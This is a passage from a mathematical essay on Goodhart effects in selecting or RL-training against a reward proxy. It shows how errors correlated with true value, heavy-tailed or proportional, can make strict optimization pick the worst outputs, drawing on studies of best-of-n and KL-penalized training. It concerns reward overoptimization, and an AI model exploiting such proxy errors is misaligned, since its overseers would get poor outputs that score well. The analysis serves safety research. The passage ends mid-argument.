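Economists have directly measured an error that falls as the true value rises. Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared the earnings that American workers reported in a census survey with the payroll records their employers sent to the Social Security Administration, treating the payroll records as the truth. After matching and exclusions, their sample had 2,924 men and 465 women, all heads of households.

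Bound and Krueger measured the errors in reported earnings in logarithms and found that they were negatively correlated with true earnings. People with low earnings tended to overstate them relative to people with high earnings. Bound and Krueger summarize the reliability of such data with the slope from a regression of true earnings on reported earnings, which is the same quantity as β above. Economists usually assume that errors are uncorrelated with the truth, in which case β reduces to a/(a + b).

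About 82 percent of the variation in men's reported earnings, and 92 percent in women's, reflected true variation. This suggests that errors varied much less than earnings, so selecting the highest reported earners would still select people with high earnings, even though errors were negatively correlated with true earnings. The formulas for normal distributions are only a rough guide to these data because the errors had thicker tails than a normal distribution.

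Language models that act as judges seem to make a similar error. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of models that score clinical tests, cites several earlier findings that such judges compress their scores toward the centre of the scale. They therefore overrate poor answers and underrate excellent ones. This does not harm selection if the order of the answers stays the same, but on a scale with few steps, compression also creates ties. A judge that gives only 3s and 4s on a five-point scale cannot distinguish the best answer from the good ones, so choosing among the 4s becomes partly random.

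### Training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the model itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The standard objective is the average score minus λ times the KL divergence of the trained model's output distribution from the original one. A smaller λ means stronger optimization. The exact optimum multiplies each output's original probability by e^(U/λ), where U is the output's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

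Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the resulting change in any other reward is a covariance under the original model. With true value as the other reward, their theorem says that for each prompt

E[V after training] − E[V] = Cov(V, e^(U/λ)) ÷ E[e^(U/λ)].

Because e^(U/λ) increases with both V and X, positive association makes the right-hand side non-negative. So the floor also holds for a model trained to the optimum of this objective.

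For normal V and X, the gain in true value is simply (a + c)/λ, and the KL divergence is (a + b + 2c)/(2λ²). If we fix the divergence at K and solve for λ, the gain becomes

√(2K) · (a + c) ÷ √(a + b + 2c).

This is the formula for a fixed selected fraction, with √(2K) in place of the selection intensity i. A divergence of about 3.55 gives the same multiplier as keeping the top 1 percent. The fixed-fraction formula's implications for harm and independence therefore also apply to training with a fixed KL budget.

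Fixing λ instead changes the answer, because the gain, (a + c)/λ, always rises with c. With a = 4, b = 1 and λ = 1, the gain is 4 under independence (c = 0) and only 2 at c = −2, even though the proxy with c = −2 ranks every output perfectly. That proxy's scores vary less, so the same penalty allows less optimization. Someone who compares two reward models at the same λ may therefore prefer the wrong one.

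These formulas hold only if E[e^(U/λ)] is finite, which is not the case when the error has a heavy upper tail. They also describe the best possible training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with this optimum on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to it, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained substantially less reward for the same divergence.

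## Heavy-tailed error and which outputs receive it

When errors follow a power law, the outputs that survive very strict selection are about as good, on average, as the outputs that tend to get enormous overratings. If error is independent of quality, those overrated outputs are a fair sample of all outputs, so the average quality of the survivors returns to the mean of all outputs, as in Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues. If they are not a fair sample, the average approaches a different value, which a short calculation gives.

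### The tail-weight formula

Write H(x) for P(X > x), the chance that an output picked at random is overrated by more than x, and suppose that H falls as a power law. Suppose also that, for outputs of value v,

P(X > x | V = v) ÷ H(x) → w(v) as x → ∞.

The tail weight w(v) is the rate of huge errors among outputs of value v, divided by the overall rate H. The weights average 1 across all outputs because H is the average of the rates at each v.

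The calculation needs two more conditions. First, V must have a much lighter upper tail than X, so that E[V; V > t/2] ÷ H(t) goes to zero. (As before, the semicolon means that every other output counts as zero.) Second, for all large x, the error rate P(X > x | V = v) must be at most B(v) · H(x), for some function B such that B(V) and |V| · B(V) both have finite averages.

Now take the average true value of the outputs that score above t, and divide its numerator and denominator by H(t):

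E[V | U > t] = (E[V; U > t] ÷ H(t)) ÷ (P(U > t) ÷ H(t)).

By the first condition, outputs worth more than t/2 contribute nothing in the limit. Any other output needs an error of at least t/2 to pass. For an output of value v, the chance of a large enough error is P(X > t − v | V = v), which is close to w(v) · H(t − v). Because H is a power law, H(t − v) ÷ H(t) tends to 1 for any fixed v, so the chance divided by H(t) tends to w(v). The second condition lets us take this limit inside the average. The numerator therefore tends to E[V w(V)] and the denominator to E[w(V)] = 1, which gives

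E[V | U > t] → E[V w(V)] = E[V] + Cov(V, w(V)).

The limit differs from the base mean, its value under independence, only by the covariance term, which is zero when w is constant. If w increases with v, the limit is higher than the base mean, so independence is a pessimistic assumption under extreme selection. If w decreases with v, the limit is lower and independence is optimistic. The average true value of outputs whose error exceeds x also approaches this limit as x goes to infinity.

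Thomas Kwa made this last point informally when asked what happens if both value and error have heavy tails. He expected real errors to depend on value, in which case the result would depend mostly on how good the most overrated outcomes are. He doubted that an outcome overrated by trillions of points would be especially good. When the conditions above hold, the average quality of the most overrated outputs determines the limit, so the questioner was too pessimistic in concluding that theory can justify any result without independence.

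Statisticians who study insurance already use the same kind of weight. Cui and Wang (2024), in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector*, call a pair of variables conditionally dependent if the ratio above converges to a positive weight at the same rate for every v. Their pairs consist of an insurer's loss and a discount factor, and their theorem is about the product of the two, whereas a proxy score is a sum. They work out the weights for several standard families of joint distributions. For two of these, the Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern and Ali-Mikhail-Haq families, the weight comes to

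w(v) = 1 + θ(2G(v) − 1),

where G(v) is the share of outputs worth at most v, and θ is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the strength of the dependence. The weight rises from 1 − θ for the worst outputs to 1 + θ for the best. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a limit of 1/2 + θ/6, so these families can only move the outcome between 1/3 and 2/3. In a third family, named after Frank, the weight of the best outputs is e^θ times that of the worst, and θ can be as large as we like. At θ = 5 the limit is 0.81.

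### Good and bad plans

Suppose half of all plans are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The reviewer scores 99 percent of plans correctly and overrates the other 1 percent by at least a point, with a chance of 1/x² that such an error exceeds x. Compare three reviewers. The first overrates 1.8 percent of the bad plans and 0.2 percent of the good ones, the second overrates 1 percent of each, and the third overrates 0.2 percent of the bad plans and 1.8 percent of the good ones. The distributions of V and X are the same for all three, but the first reviewer's tail weights are 1.8 for bad plans and 0.2 for good ones, and the third reviewer's are the reverse. The average true value of the selected plans is:

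| Selected fraction | Large errors favour bad plans | Independent error | Large errors favour good plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Top 0.01 percent | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Top millionth | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The top 1 percent consists of exactly the overrated plans, so its average already equals the limit. The average rises a little under stricter selection because a good plan starts one point ahead, which helps when the cutoff is 3 or 4 but not when it is 100.

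At the top 10 percent, the three reviewers look about equally good, so someone who checked only at that level could easily mistake the first reviewer for the second. Selecting the top 1 percent would then give 0.10, not the 0.50 expected if errors were independent.

A moderate difference in the reviewer's behaviour can produce weights like these. With a tail of 1/x², making every error s times as large multiplies the chance of a huge error by s². If errors on bad plans are three times as large as those on good plans, huge errors are nine times as common among bad plans, which is the ratio of 1.8 to 0.2. With a thinner power-law tail, such as 1/x¹⁰, errors on bad plans need to be only about 25 percent larger to give the same ratio. For light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, any such difference in scale makes the ratio grow without limit as x increases.

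### How far the limit can move

If we know only that no kind of output gets huge errors more than C times as often as average, we can bound the limit. E[V w(V)] is lowest when the worst outputs have weight C and all others have weight 0. Because the weights average 1, those worst outputs make up a share 1/C of the total. The limit is therefore at least the average value of the worst 1/C of outputs and, by the same argument, at most the average of the best 1/C. If V is normal with standard deviation 1 and C = 2, the limit is within 0.80 of the base mean. At C = 1, which is the independent case, both bounds equal the base mean.

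Without a bound on the weights, the limit can be anything. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let

w(v) = exp(θv − θ²/2).

Multiplying the normal density by this weight gives another normal density, centred at θ instead of 0, so the limit is θ. For errors with a tail of 1/x², θ = 1 means that errors grow by about 65 percent with each standard deviation of true value. Strict selection then gives outputs one standard deviation better than average. If errors shrink at the same rate, θ is −1 and selection gives outputs one standard deviation worse than average. If error were independent of true value, the limit would be 0.

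This example shows why the second condition sets only an upper limit and doesn't require equally fast convergence at every v. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an output with a weight of 1,000 can't get huge errors 1,000 times as often as average until the average rate of those errors is below one in a thousand. Cui and Wang prove that their stricter condition forces the weight to be bounded, which would rule out the exponential weight here.

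A constant weight doesn't imply independence, as they also show. Suppose a reviewer ignores the plans and draws every score from a power law. The error is then the random score minus the plan's true value, so it falls by one point for each point of quality, and it is far from independent. But subtracting a few points from a huge random number hardly changes the chance that it is huge, so w(v) = 1 for every v. The limit is the base mean, the same as under independence. (With this reviewer, though, selection never helps at any cutoff.)

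For heavy-tailed error, the catastrophic outcome doesn't require full independence. Under the conditions above, the average returns to the base mean exactly when Cov(V, w(V)) is zero. This could happen, for example, when huge errors are most common among middling outputs and equally rare among the very good and the very bad. Kwa and colleagues asked for weaker assumptions, and zero covariance is one, although it has to be stated for extreme errors in particular.

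### Exponential value and Pareto error

Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a case in which the dependence is much stronger than any finite weight allows. True value has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. The error has a Pareto distribution, a power law with a minimum η, and P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1). A larger b means a lighter tail. The two are linked by

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)).

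If b = 3 and η = 1, the probability of an error above 3 is 0.45 for an output worth 0.1, 0.0003 for an output worth 1, and 1/9 across all outputs.

For any fixed positive v, the chance of a huge error shrinks far faster than the overall rate, so w(v) = 0. Yet the weights average 1 at every finite x, which means that all the weight collects on values closer and closer to 0. The second condition fails, and the formula above doesn't apply. But we can see the result directly, because among outputs with an error above x, V is again exponential, with mean (η/x)^(b−1). Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that conditioning on the score gives the same rate:

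E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1) for large m.

With b = 3 and η = 1, this gives 0.01 at a score of 10, compared with a limit of 1 if V and X are independent. However, the approximation is poor at a score as low as 10. Evaluating the integrals in their proof gives about 0.14, because roughly one survivor in 80 is worth more than 9 and would pass with any error. By a score of 20, the exact average is 0.0025, as the formula predicts. Under independence the average is about 1.5 at a score of 10 and falls toward 1 from there. (The same cutoff keeps 1.0 percent of outputs in the dependent case and 1.3 percent in the independent one, so the comparison is close to fair.)

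Majka and El-Mhamdi say their result is consistent with an earlier finding by El-Mhamdi and Hoang that heavy-tailed error hurts the goal. But the heavy tail explains only the fall back to the base mean of 1, and the dependence explains the further fall to 0.

They also conclude that value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, since a larger b makes (η/m)^(b−1) smaller. At a score of 20, the average value is about 0.0010 for b = 4 and 0.0025 for b = 3. At a score of 10 the order reverses, with averages of 1.1 for b = 4 and 0.14 for b = 3, because a lighter tail puts fewer overrated outputs among the truly good ones.

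At a given selected fraction, this effect of the tail disappears as selection becomes very strict. The share of outputs that score above m is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so the average true value becomes about equal to the selected fraction, whatever b is. For example, once the approximation holds, the top 0.01 percent by score has an average value of about 0.0001. Changing b changes the size of the errors but not which outputs get the largest ones. Picking the worst outputs on purpose would give an average of half the selected fraction, so the average under this proxy is within a factor of two of the worst possible.

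### Zero correlation with heavy tails

For heavy tails, we can compare zero correlation with independence by using Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls as 1/x³. One way to make such a variable is to divide a normal random number by a random positive number that is occasionally close to zero. If V and X have separate divisors, they are independent. If they share a divisor, their individual distributions are the same and they are still uncorrelated, but their extreme values tend to occur together. Unlike in the earlier examples, V now has as heavy a tail as X, so average true value grows without limit in either case, and we compare how much of a high score is true value.

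If V and X share a divisor, they are independent normal variables once we know its value. The average true value at a score of u is then u · a²/(a² + b²), where a and b are now the scales of V and X. This formula doesn't depend on the divisor, so it also holds when we don't know the divisor. If V and X have separate divisors, a huge score almost always comes from one huge draw. That draw is V's with probability a³/(a³ + b³), which is also V's average share of the score.

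| | Uncorrelated, shared divisor | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Error has twice the scale of value | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Value has twice the scale of error | 4/5 | 8/9 |

So independence is pessimistic when error is the larger part of the score and optimistic when value is. The shared divisor also makes very high scores somewhat more common, which affects comparisons that select a fixed fraction of outputs. After allowing for this, the average true value under extreme selection is nearly twice as high with the shared divisor as with independence in the first row, and about 3 percent lower in the second. The two averages are equal when the scale of value is about 1.4 times that of error.

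The shared-divisor and independent cases also differ in risk, which the average does not show. When errors have twice the scale, about 19 percent of the top-scoring outputs in the shared-divisor case have a negative true value, and their losses grow in proportion to the score. Under independence, many top-scoring outputs also have negative true values, but only of ordinary size. Someone who cares about the worst selected output might prefer the independent case despite its lower average.

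The independent prediction can fail even when value and error are not extreme together. Studies of *risk contagion* ask a similar question about pairs of heavy-tailed risks: how bad one is on average when the other is extreme. *Risk contagion under regular variation and asymptotic tail independence* (2016) shows that a high level of one risk can have more than a small influence on the average of the other, even if the two almost never reach very high levels together. Similarly, the value of the plans that are only good or bad never exceeds 1, but it still depends strongly on whether the error is huge.

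El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which even stronger checks than zero correlation fail. True value V is at most 0, and −V is exponential with mean 1, so the average before selection is −1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value, so measuring its mean and standard deviation at each level of quality would show no difference. But its tail is thicker for worse outputs. The chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x⁴ for the best outputs, as 1/x^3.5 for outputs worth −1, and ever closer to 1/x³ as value decreases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average true value of the selected outputs goes to minus infinity as the selected fraction shrinks. No finite weight describes this case, because bad outputs' chance of an error above x, divided by good outputs' chance, grows without limit as x increases.

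True value falls extremely slowly, however, because very bad outputs are rare and their thicker error tails make up for this only at enormous errors. Ignoring constant factors, the most common true value among outputs with an error of x is about 1 − √(ln x), with x in units of the error's typical size. For that value to reach −3, the error must be about 9 million times its typical size, which happens to fewer than one output in 10²⁰. The example proves that equal means and variances can't guarantee a floor on true value, but this mechanism alone wouldn't make value fall far for anyone filtering a realistic number of outputs.

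## Error proportional to value

Many errors grow with the thing they distort. A reviewer who estimates how many hours a plan will save may be off by a quarter in either direction, which means 10 hours for a plan that saves 40 and 100 hours for one that saves 400. To model this, let the score be the true value times a random factor M that is independent of V:

U = V · M, so that X = V(M − 1).

If M averages 1, the proxy is unbiased, but X depends on V because the spread of the errors grows in proportion to value.

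*Constructing Goodhart* quotes John Maxwell's recommendation to maximize a proxy as hard as possible when it is the goal plus unrelated noise "that's roughly constant in magnitude". The plan with the highest score then tends to have both high noise and high value. Proportional error doesn't meet his condition, but the result can be better or worse than with independent error. As before, the independent case has the same errors, shuffled at random among the plans.

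Suppose for now that V is positive and M is never negative. The score then rises with both V and M, which are independent and therefore associated, so selection can't lower average true value below the base mean. Better plans also get larger underratings, so V and X need not be positively associated, but the result still holds.

### Taking logarithms

Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the scores. Since

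log U = log V + log M,

keeping the top 1 percent by U is the same as keeping the top 1 percent by log U. On the logarithmic scale the error is independent of value, so the theorems about independent error apply to log V.

The simplest case is lognormal value and a lognormal factor. Let log V and log M be normal with variances a and b. Each extra unit of log U then adds, on average, a/(a + b) units of log V. If the medians of V and M are both 1, the median true value at a score of u is

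u^(a/(a+b)).

With a = b, an output that scores 10,000 typically has a true value of 100 and an error factor of 100. Its score is about 9,900 points too high, but the output is still 100 times as good as the median.

For a selected fraction q, let z be the point that a standard normal variable Z exceeds with probability q. The average true value of the selected outputs is

E[V] · P(Z > z − a/√(a + b)) ÷ q.

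With a = b = 1, the mean of V before selection is 1.65. The top 1 percent by score have an average V of 8.7, compared with 15.2 when selecting directly on V. For the top millionth, the averages are 43 and 144. Whatever the variances, the average V grows without limit as selection on the score gets stricter, though a large b slows the growth.

If the error has the same distribution but is independent of V, average true value returns to the base mean. The upper tail of V(M − 1) is roughly that of a lognormal variable with log-variance a + b, which is much heavier than the tail of V, so Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues applies. For a = b = 1, the top millionth would have an average true value of about 1.7, not 43, so independence is a very pessimistic assumption here.

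### A factor with a power-law tail

Now let the chance that M exceeds x fall as 1/x^β, while V has a much lighter tail. An output of value v scores above t only if M exceeds t/v, and for a high threshold

P(M > t/v) ≈ v^β · P(M > t).

With β = 2, a plan that is twice as good is four times as likely to clear the threshold, however high the threshold is, because doubling V halves the error factor it needs to get there. Under independent heavy-tailed error, a better plan's advantage fades as the threshold rises.

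Averaging over v gives a result known as Breiman's lemma:

P(VM > t) ÷ P(M > t) → E[V^β].

Jessen and Mikosch (*Regularly Varying Functions*, 2006) note that people usually credit the lemma to Leo Breiman's 1965 paper, although he did not prove it for every β. The same proof works in general if the light factor has a finite moment of order slightly higher than β. If the heavy factor's tail is a constant times 1/x^β, without slowly varying corrections, a finite E[V^β] is enough. Denisov and Zwart studied when the moment condition can be weaker in other cases.

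The same reasoning applied to E[V; VM > t] gives the average true value under extreme selection:

E[V | U > t] → E[V^(β+1)] ÷ E[V^β].

This is the tail-weight formula with w(v) proportional to v^β. A proposition in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026) implies the stronger result that the whole distribution of V among the highest scorers approaches its original distribution reweighted by v^β.

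If V is exponential with mean 1 and β = 2, the limit is 6/2 = 3. Independent error with the same distribution would also have a power-law tail, but it would return the average to 1. If P(M > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, the top 2 percent already average 3.0. For exponential V with mean 1, the limit is β + 1, so a factor with a thinner tail gives a higher limit. When V is lognormal with log-variance a, the limit is e^(aβ) times the base mean.

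Proportional error helps more when value varies more relative to its size. If plans are worth 4, 5 or 6, equally often, the limit for β = 2 is 405/77, or 5.26, only slightly better than the 5 expected under independent error. The best plan is worth only 1.5 times as much as the worst, so it is only 2.25 times as likely to get a huge score.

The gain disappears if the factor's tail is heavier than any power law. For example, if P(M > x) falls as 1/(log x)³, then log M has a power-law tail, and doubling V hardly changes the chance of clearing a very high threshold. If V has a light tail, its average above the threshold returns to the base mean as the threshold rises, just as under independence. Such a factor has an infinite mean, so it would be an odd model of a reviewer.

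If V's tail is only slightly lighter than M's, there may be no plateau. Suppose P(V > x) = 1/x^2.5 and P(M > x) = 1/x², both for x above 1. Reweighting V by v² gives a distribution with an infinite mean, so the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit. The average also grows without limit when the error is independent of value, but with proportional error it is eventually four times as high.

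### Value with the heavier tail

Breiman's lemma also covers the reverse case, in which V has a power-law tail of index α and M a light one. Then

P(VM > t) ≈ E[M^α] · P(V > t).

Jessen and Mikosch give an application in which either case can arise. Models of financial returns often treat a return as volatility times a random shock. In many of them the shocks are normal and volatility has a power-law tail, so extreme returns come mainly from extreme volatility. If instead volatility is lognormal and the shocks follow a power law, extreme returns come mainly from extreme shocks.

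When V has the heavier tail, its average among the selected outputs grows without limit under both proportional and independent error. The useful comparison is with selecting the same fraction directly on V. Under extreme selection, proportional error achieves a share of that best attainable average equal to

E[M^(α−1)] ÷ E[M^α]^((α−1)/α).

Let M be 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that the reviewer scores each plan at either zero or twice its value. For α = 2 the share is 1/√2, or about 71 percent. The top 1 percent by score is then a random half of the top 2 percent by value, so every selected plan is very good, but the reviewer has rejected half of the best ones.

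If the errors are independent of value, they have the same distribution as before, V or −V with even odds, but each one goes to a random plan. For independent variables with power-law tails, the chance that the sum exceeds a high threshold is about the sum of the chances that each variable does, as Jessen and Mikosch set out. Large positive errors are half as common as large values, so two thirds of the selected plans owe their scores to high value and one third to a large error. The average value of the selected plans is 1/√1.5, or about 82 percent, of the best attainable. Independence is therefore optimistic here, because an independent error almost never takes much from an excellent plan's score, while a proportional error can wipe out any score, however high.

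The result depends on the tail of V:

| Tail index of V (α) | Proportional error | Independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63% | 87% |
| 2 | 71% | 82% |
| 3 | 79% | 76% |
| 5 | 87% | 72% |

The figures are shares of the best attainable average under extreme selection. Independence changes from optimistic to pessimistic at an index of about 2.7. As the tail gets thinner, the best 2 percent of plans become nearly as good as the best 1 percent, so discarding half of the best plans loses less value. Under independence, a third of the selected plans are ordinary at every index, so that loss remains.

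The averages again don't reflect a difference in risk. At α = 2, the reviewer with proportional error has the lower average but never selects an ordinary plan under strict selection, while the reviewer with independent error often does.

The comparison also depends on the units of the score. A reviewer who multiplies every score by ten, so that M is 0 or 20, ranks the plans as before and still gets 71 percent. But the errors are now −V or 19V, and independent errors with that distribution would give only 7 percent. If M is 0 or 1, the reviewer never overrates anything, and independent errors would give 100 percent. So changing the units alone can turn independence from an optimistic assumption into a pessimistic one.

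Requiring M to average 1 removes this ambiguity. For α = 2, proportional error then gives a share of

1 ÷ √(1 + Var(M)),

while independent error gives the same expression with the variance replaced by the part of it that comes from overratings, E[(M − 1)²; M > 1]. Underratings reduce the proportional result but not the independent one. At this tail index, independence is therefore optimistic for every unbiased factor that varies at all.

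### Negative values

If some outputs have negative value but M is always positive, the score always has the same sign as the value. A cutoff above zero therefore excludes every harmful output.

When every value is negative, as with costs, the ranking can still be worse than independence predicts. Suppose plans cost 1 or 2 with even odds, so that V is −1 or −2, and let M be exponential with mean 1. The best possible score is 0, and both kinds of plan approach it when M is close to 0. A plan that costs 1 is about twice as likely to score very near 0 as a plan that costs 2, so the top 5 percent by score cost 1.34 on average, against 1.5 for all plans. With independent errors of the same distribution, the top 5 percent would all cost 1. Errors can't exceed 2, so plans that cost 1 could score as high as 1, but plans that cost 2 could score no higher than 0.

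That comparison reverses if costs have a power-law tail. A very expensive plan can then be greatly overrated. If error is independent, these large overratings go to plans at random, and the average returns to the base mean. If error is proportional, they go only to very expensive plans, whose scores still can't rise above 0.

The danger comes when value can have either sign and the factor can turn negative. Gui and colleagues give the example

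U = V(1 + ε),

where ε is normal with mean 0. If ε is below −1, a harmful output gets a positive score. They show that if the worst value is larger in magnitude than the best, best-of-n converges to the worst value as n grows. It is a special case of their result on errors whose variance depends on value.

Suppose V is −2 or 1 with even odds and ε has a standard deviation of 1. To score 10, the good output needs ε = 9 and the bad one needs ε = −6. Errors of at least six standard deviations in one direction are about 9 billion times as common as errors of at least nine, so an output that scores above 10 is almost certainly a bad one. With independent error of the same distribution as Vε, whose tail is about as thin as a normal one, strict selection would find the good outputs. The average true value of the selected outputs is:

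| Selected fraction | Proportional error | Independent error |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Top 9 percent | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Top 1.4 percent | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Top 0.14 percent | −0.50 | 0.99 |
| Top 0.013 percent | −1.64 | 0.99 |
| Limit | −2 | 1 |

Mild selection works well with both kinds of error, and the proportional case only becomes worse than chance when selection is stricter than about one in 740. This happens at a threshold of 4, which good and bad outputs are equally likely to clear because good ones need an ε of 3 and bad ones an ε of −3. The point at which selection becomes harmful is very sensitive to the size of the error. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, an error of 3 is six standard deviations, and selection only becomes harmful at about one in a billion.

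The limit also matters little if the best and worst values are nearly equal in magnitude. With a worst value of −1.1, the best and worst outputs are equally likely to clear a threshold of 22, but either would need an error of 21 standard deviations to do so. Nobody will ever select that strictly, so in practice selection favors the good outputs.

Good outputs also dominate in the limit when good and bad values have exactly equal magnitudes. A score of 10 requires ε = 9 for an output worth 1 and ε = −11 for one worth −1, which makes the good output about 485 million times as likely. Gui and colleagues simulated proportional error with V spread evenly between −√3 and √3, and average true value kept rising up to the largest n they tried, 512. It also rose with normally distributed V. When V was 0 or 1, true value levelled off early. An output worth 0 always scores exactly 0 under this model,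 so any output with a positive score must be good.

Under proportional error, whether independence is pessimistic depends on the sign of V and on whether V or the factor has the heavier tail. If V is positive and the factor has the heavier tail, independence is pessimistic, because good outputs keep an advantage that they would lose under independent error. If V is positive and has the heavier tail, the answer also depends on how heavy that tail is and how often the factor lowers the scores of the best outputs. If V can be negative and the factor can change sign, independence can be so optimistic that it predicts strict selection will find the best output when it actually finds the worst.

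## Error concentrated on low-value outputs

A reviewer may judge good plans more accurately than bad ones, because a good plan is often clear enough to check step by step, while a bad one may be so confusing that the reviewer's score is little more than a guess. Suppose the errors at every level of quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0, so they are unbiased and light-tailed. If they were also independent of quality, strict selection would find the best plans. But the worst plans get the largest errors, so strict selection finds the worst plans instead.

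### Larger errors on bad plans

Let half of all plans be good (V = 1) and half bad (V = 0). Half of the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half a standard deviation of 1.5. One reviewer makes the larger errors on the bad plans, another makes them on the good plans, and a third makes them on a random half. The separate distributions of V and X are the same in all three cases. The average true value of the selected plans is:

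| Selected fraction | Larger errors on bad plans | Independent error | Larger errors on good plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Top millionth | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Independence is optimistic about the reviewer who makes larger errors on bad plans and pessimistic about the one who makes them on good plans.

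Selection becomes worse than chance once a bad plan is more likely than a good one to clear the cutoff. The two are equally likely to clear it when the cutoff is the same number of standard deviations above each plan's true value. That number is

z = (gap in value) ÷ (difference in standard deviations),

so selection does harm when it keeps a smaller fraction than P(Z > z), where Z is a standard normal variable. Here z is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and harm begins at the top 2.3 percent. If the bad plans' errors had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, z would be 4 and harm would begin at about one in 32,000. At 1.1, z would be 10, and nobody would ever select strictly enough to notice. A modest difference in error size can therefore reverse the limit without affecting any selection that people actually do.

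Gui and colleagues prove the general result in their Proposition 3.4. Let V be bounded, and let the error at value v be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v), where σ is continuous. If σ is largest at exactly one value that V can take, then the average true value of the selected outputs tends to that value as selection gets stricter. Best-of-n has the same limit. For example, if the reviewer is least reliable about middling plans, strict selection returns middling plans. Strict selection is worse than choosing at random if the limit is below the base mean.

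The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s for an output worth v. Apart from a constant, it is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

The first term grows with s² and depends on v only through the standard deviation σ. The second term grows in proportion to s and contains v directly. When σ is the same for every output, so is the first term, and the second term favours high values. When σ varies, the first term eventually outweighs the others as s grows. In the example, a score of 10 requires an error of 9 standard deviations from a good plan but only 6.7 from a bad one. A bad plan is therefore about 58 million times as likely to get that score, even though it needs a larger error.

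For outputs that are simply good or bad, Gui and colleagues extend this into an order of priority. The group whose errors have the heavier kind of tail dominates the extreme scores. If both groups have the same kind of tail, the group with the larger error scale dominates, and value matters only if the scales are also equal. Bad outputs can therefore dominate the highest scores even when their typical errors are smaller. For example, suppose errors on good outputs are normal with a standard deviation of 1, while errors on bad outputs follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bad outputs eventually dominate, but only when selection is stricter than about one in 640 million.

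When outputs are classed as good or bad, this effect can be measured without assuming a distribution. The odds that an output with score s is good are the base odds multiplied by the ratio of the density of s among good outputs to its density among bad ones. If this ratio goes to zero at the top of the scale, strict selection finds only bad outputs. Someone with enough labelled outputs can estimate the ratio directly, but only up to the highest scores those outputs reach.

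### A simulation with a decreasing variance

Gui and colleagues tested their proposition with V spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They made the error's standard deviation proportional to e^(V/√3) in one set of simulations and to e^(−V/√3) in the other. In the second set, the error's standard deviation was about 7.4 times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. In each set, they scaled the errors to give six correlations between score and value, from 0.5 to 0.95, then ran best-of-n with n up to 512, using 20,000 sets of candidates for each case.

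When errors grew with value, the average true value was highest at n = 512 in all six cases. When errors shrank with value, it peaked earlier and then fell in four cases, by more than chance could explain. The peaks came at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively, and the falls ranged from 0.600 to 1.939. Since no output is worth more than √3 (about 1.732), the winner at n = 512 in the case with the largest fall was on average at least 0.2 below the base mean.

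The average showed no supported decline up to n = 512 at correlations of 0.9 and 0.95. The proposition still predicts that it will eventually go to −√3, the worst possible value, so here too a higher correlation only postpones the failure.

Standard quality checks would not have caught all of these failures. In the case with a correlation of 0.8, the proxy's rank accuracy, a measure of how often it puts outputs in the right order, was 0.828. A proxy can score this well and still fail because rank accuracy averages over all outputs, while best-of-512 depends mostly on the top fraction of a percent. The simulation confirms the mechanism, but a sevenfold difference in error size is large, and the simulation does not establish how often real proxies have errors like these.

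### Errors only on middling outputs

Kwa and colleagues use a similar idea to show that their theorem for light-tailed error needs more than an unbiased proxy. In their example, introduced earlier, V is standard normal and only outputs with V between −1 and 1 get errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. They give the limit of the average true value as 0, but it is actually 1.

Outputs outside the band have no error, so they pass a cutoff t only if their value is at least t, and the probability of that falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). An output inside the band needs a large error to pass, but the probability of a large enough error falls only as e^(−t²/8). At high cutoffs, practically every output that passes is therefore from the band. The average value in the band is 0, so if every output in the band were equally likely to pass, the average value of the outputs that pass would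 tend to 0 as t rises.

All errors in the band have the same standard deviation, so outputs with higher value are more likely to pass the cutoff. An output worth 1 needs a smaller error than an output worth 0, and if the errors are normally distributed, this advantage grows with the cutoff. At a cutoff of 40, an output worth 1 is about 20,000 times as likely to pass as one worth 0. The outputs that pass are therefore concentrated at the band's upper edge. Gui and colleagues describe the same effect for proportional error when the best and worst values are equal in magnitude.

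The average approaches 1 slowly. At a cutoff of 40, it is about 0.89, compared with about 8 if error were independent of value. Fewer than one output in 10⁸⁵ would pass that cutoff, so these numbers only illustrate the limit. Kwa and colleagues' main point still holds after the correction, because the average stays bounded here but grows without limit under independence.

At realistic levels of selection the two cases compare as follows. The independent case has the same errors, including the zeros, assigned to outputs at random:

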